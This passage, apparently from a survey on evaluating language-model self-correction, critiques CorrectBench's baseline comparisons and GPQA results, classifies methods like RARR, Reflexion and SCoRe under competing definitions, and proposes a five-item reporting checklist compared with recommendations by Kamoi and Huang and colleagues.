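| Intrinsic, with Reflexion | −1.3 | −5.0 | +10.8 | −1.8 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
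| Intrinsic, without Reflexion | +2.0 | −1.3 | +14.1 | +3.9 | +8.0 | +3.5 |
| External | +3.6 | +1.2 | +11.3 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +6.5 |

Under the information rule, the remaining intrinsic gains are doubtful because CorrectBench compares each method with a separate baseline prompt instead of the method's own first answers. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification could therefore both beat the baseline without correcting anything. Self-Refine's prompt contains nine worked examples and requires solutions in Python, while the baseline prompt has no examples. Chain-of-Verification first prompts the model for a concise answer, and its later steps let the model reason at greater length.

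The large gains on GPQA need particular caution. Guessing among the four options should score about 25%, but the baseline scored only 18.6%. Unless CorrectBench removed the options, the grading program probably couldn't read some of the baseline's answers, and a longer procedure may have raised the score by fixing their format.

A separate test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives more direct evidence of correction, because it starts from answers already marked right or wrong. On three question sets, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would raise accuracy only for a model whose initial accuracy is below about 84%. RARR did better, correcting 47.1% of the wrong answers and making 4.5% of the right ones wrong.

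Under the system rule, RARR and RATT now count as self-correction instead of external correction, because search is one of the system's tools. Reflexion with tools also now counts as self-correction, as long as no answer key controls its retries.

The fine-tuned group overlaps with the other two because a model with extra training may or may not receive feedback when it revises. A fine-tuned model that revises without feedback, such as one trained with SCoRe, passes the source rule. (CorrectBench's "SCORE" is a different method.) The size of these gains is also hard to interpret, because CorrectBench compares models built on Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen with a single baseline. SuperCorrect, applied to a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, scored 27.6 points above that baseline on GSM8K, and much of the difference may come from the underlying model.

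### What a paper should report

Most of these uncertainties come from missing details. Readers could apply whichever definition they prefer if every paper on self-correction reported five things:

1. *The boundary of the system.* Name the models, tools and people that take part, and say which of them will be present in use. If several copies of a model take part, say whether they count as one model.
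2. *Every source of information.* Include the prompts, tests, search results and other models' comments. Also list any graded answers that the researchers used to train the model or choose its prompts.
3. *The stop rule.* State what ends the loop or triggers another attempt, and whether that decision uses an answer key or hidden tests.
4. *What the first attempt had.* Print the first prompt next to the correction prompt, and list any tool, example or instruction that only the correction step received.
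5. *A resampling baseline.* Give fresh attempts the same number of calls and the same way of choosing an answer, at a temperature above 0.

The satisfiability study by Stav and colleagues used one model without tools. When revising, the model received only the formula, its first assignment and a fixed prompt, and the loop stopped after one revision. On its first attempt, the model had the whole formula but not the advice to check each clause. The study had no resampling baseline. These entries are enough to apply every rule except the reliability rule, which also requires the checker's error rates.

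The checklist by Kamoi and colleagues covers some of the same points. They recommend that researchers state their question and the type of correction, write strong first prompts, and use the available tools and training as fully as possible for the first attempt. They also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for example by how accurately it detects errors. This would supply the missing error rates and is worth adding to the list above as a sixth item.

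Kamoi and colleagues rule out answer keys entirely in their list, while a list meant to serve all four definitions can allow them if the paper discloses their use.

They also require strong baselines that use similar amounts of compute, but only for claims that self-correction beats other methods. Huang and colleagues want such baselines, along with an analysis of compute use, whenever someone proposes a new self-correction method. The broader requirement seems better, because a gain can come from the extra attempts even when the first answer was generated under fair conditions.

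Beyond the five items, Kamoi and colleagues require researchers who report negative results to use strong correction prompts and to disclose any tools they left out that a real user would have. Otherwise a paper could report that a model can't correct itself when it has only shown that one weak prompt didn't work.
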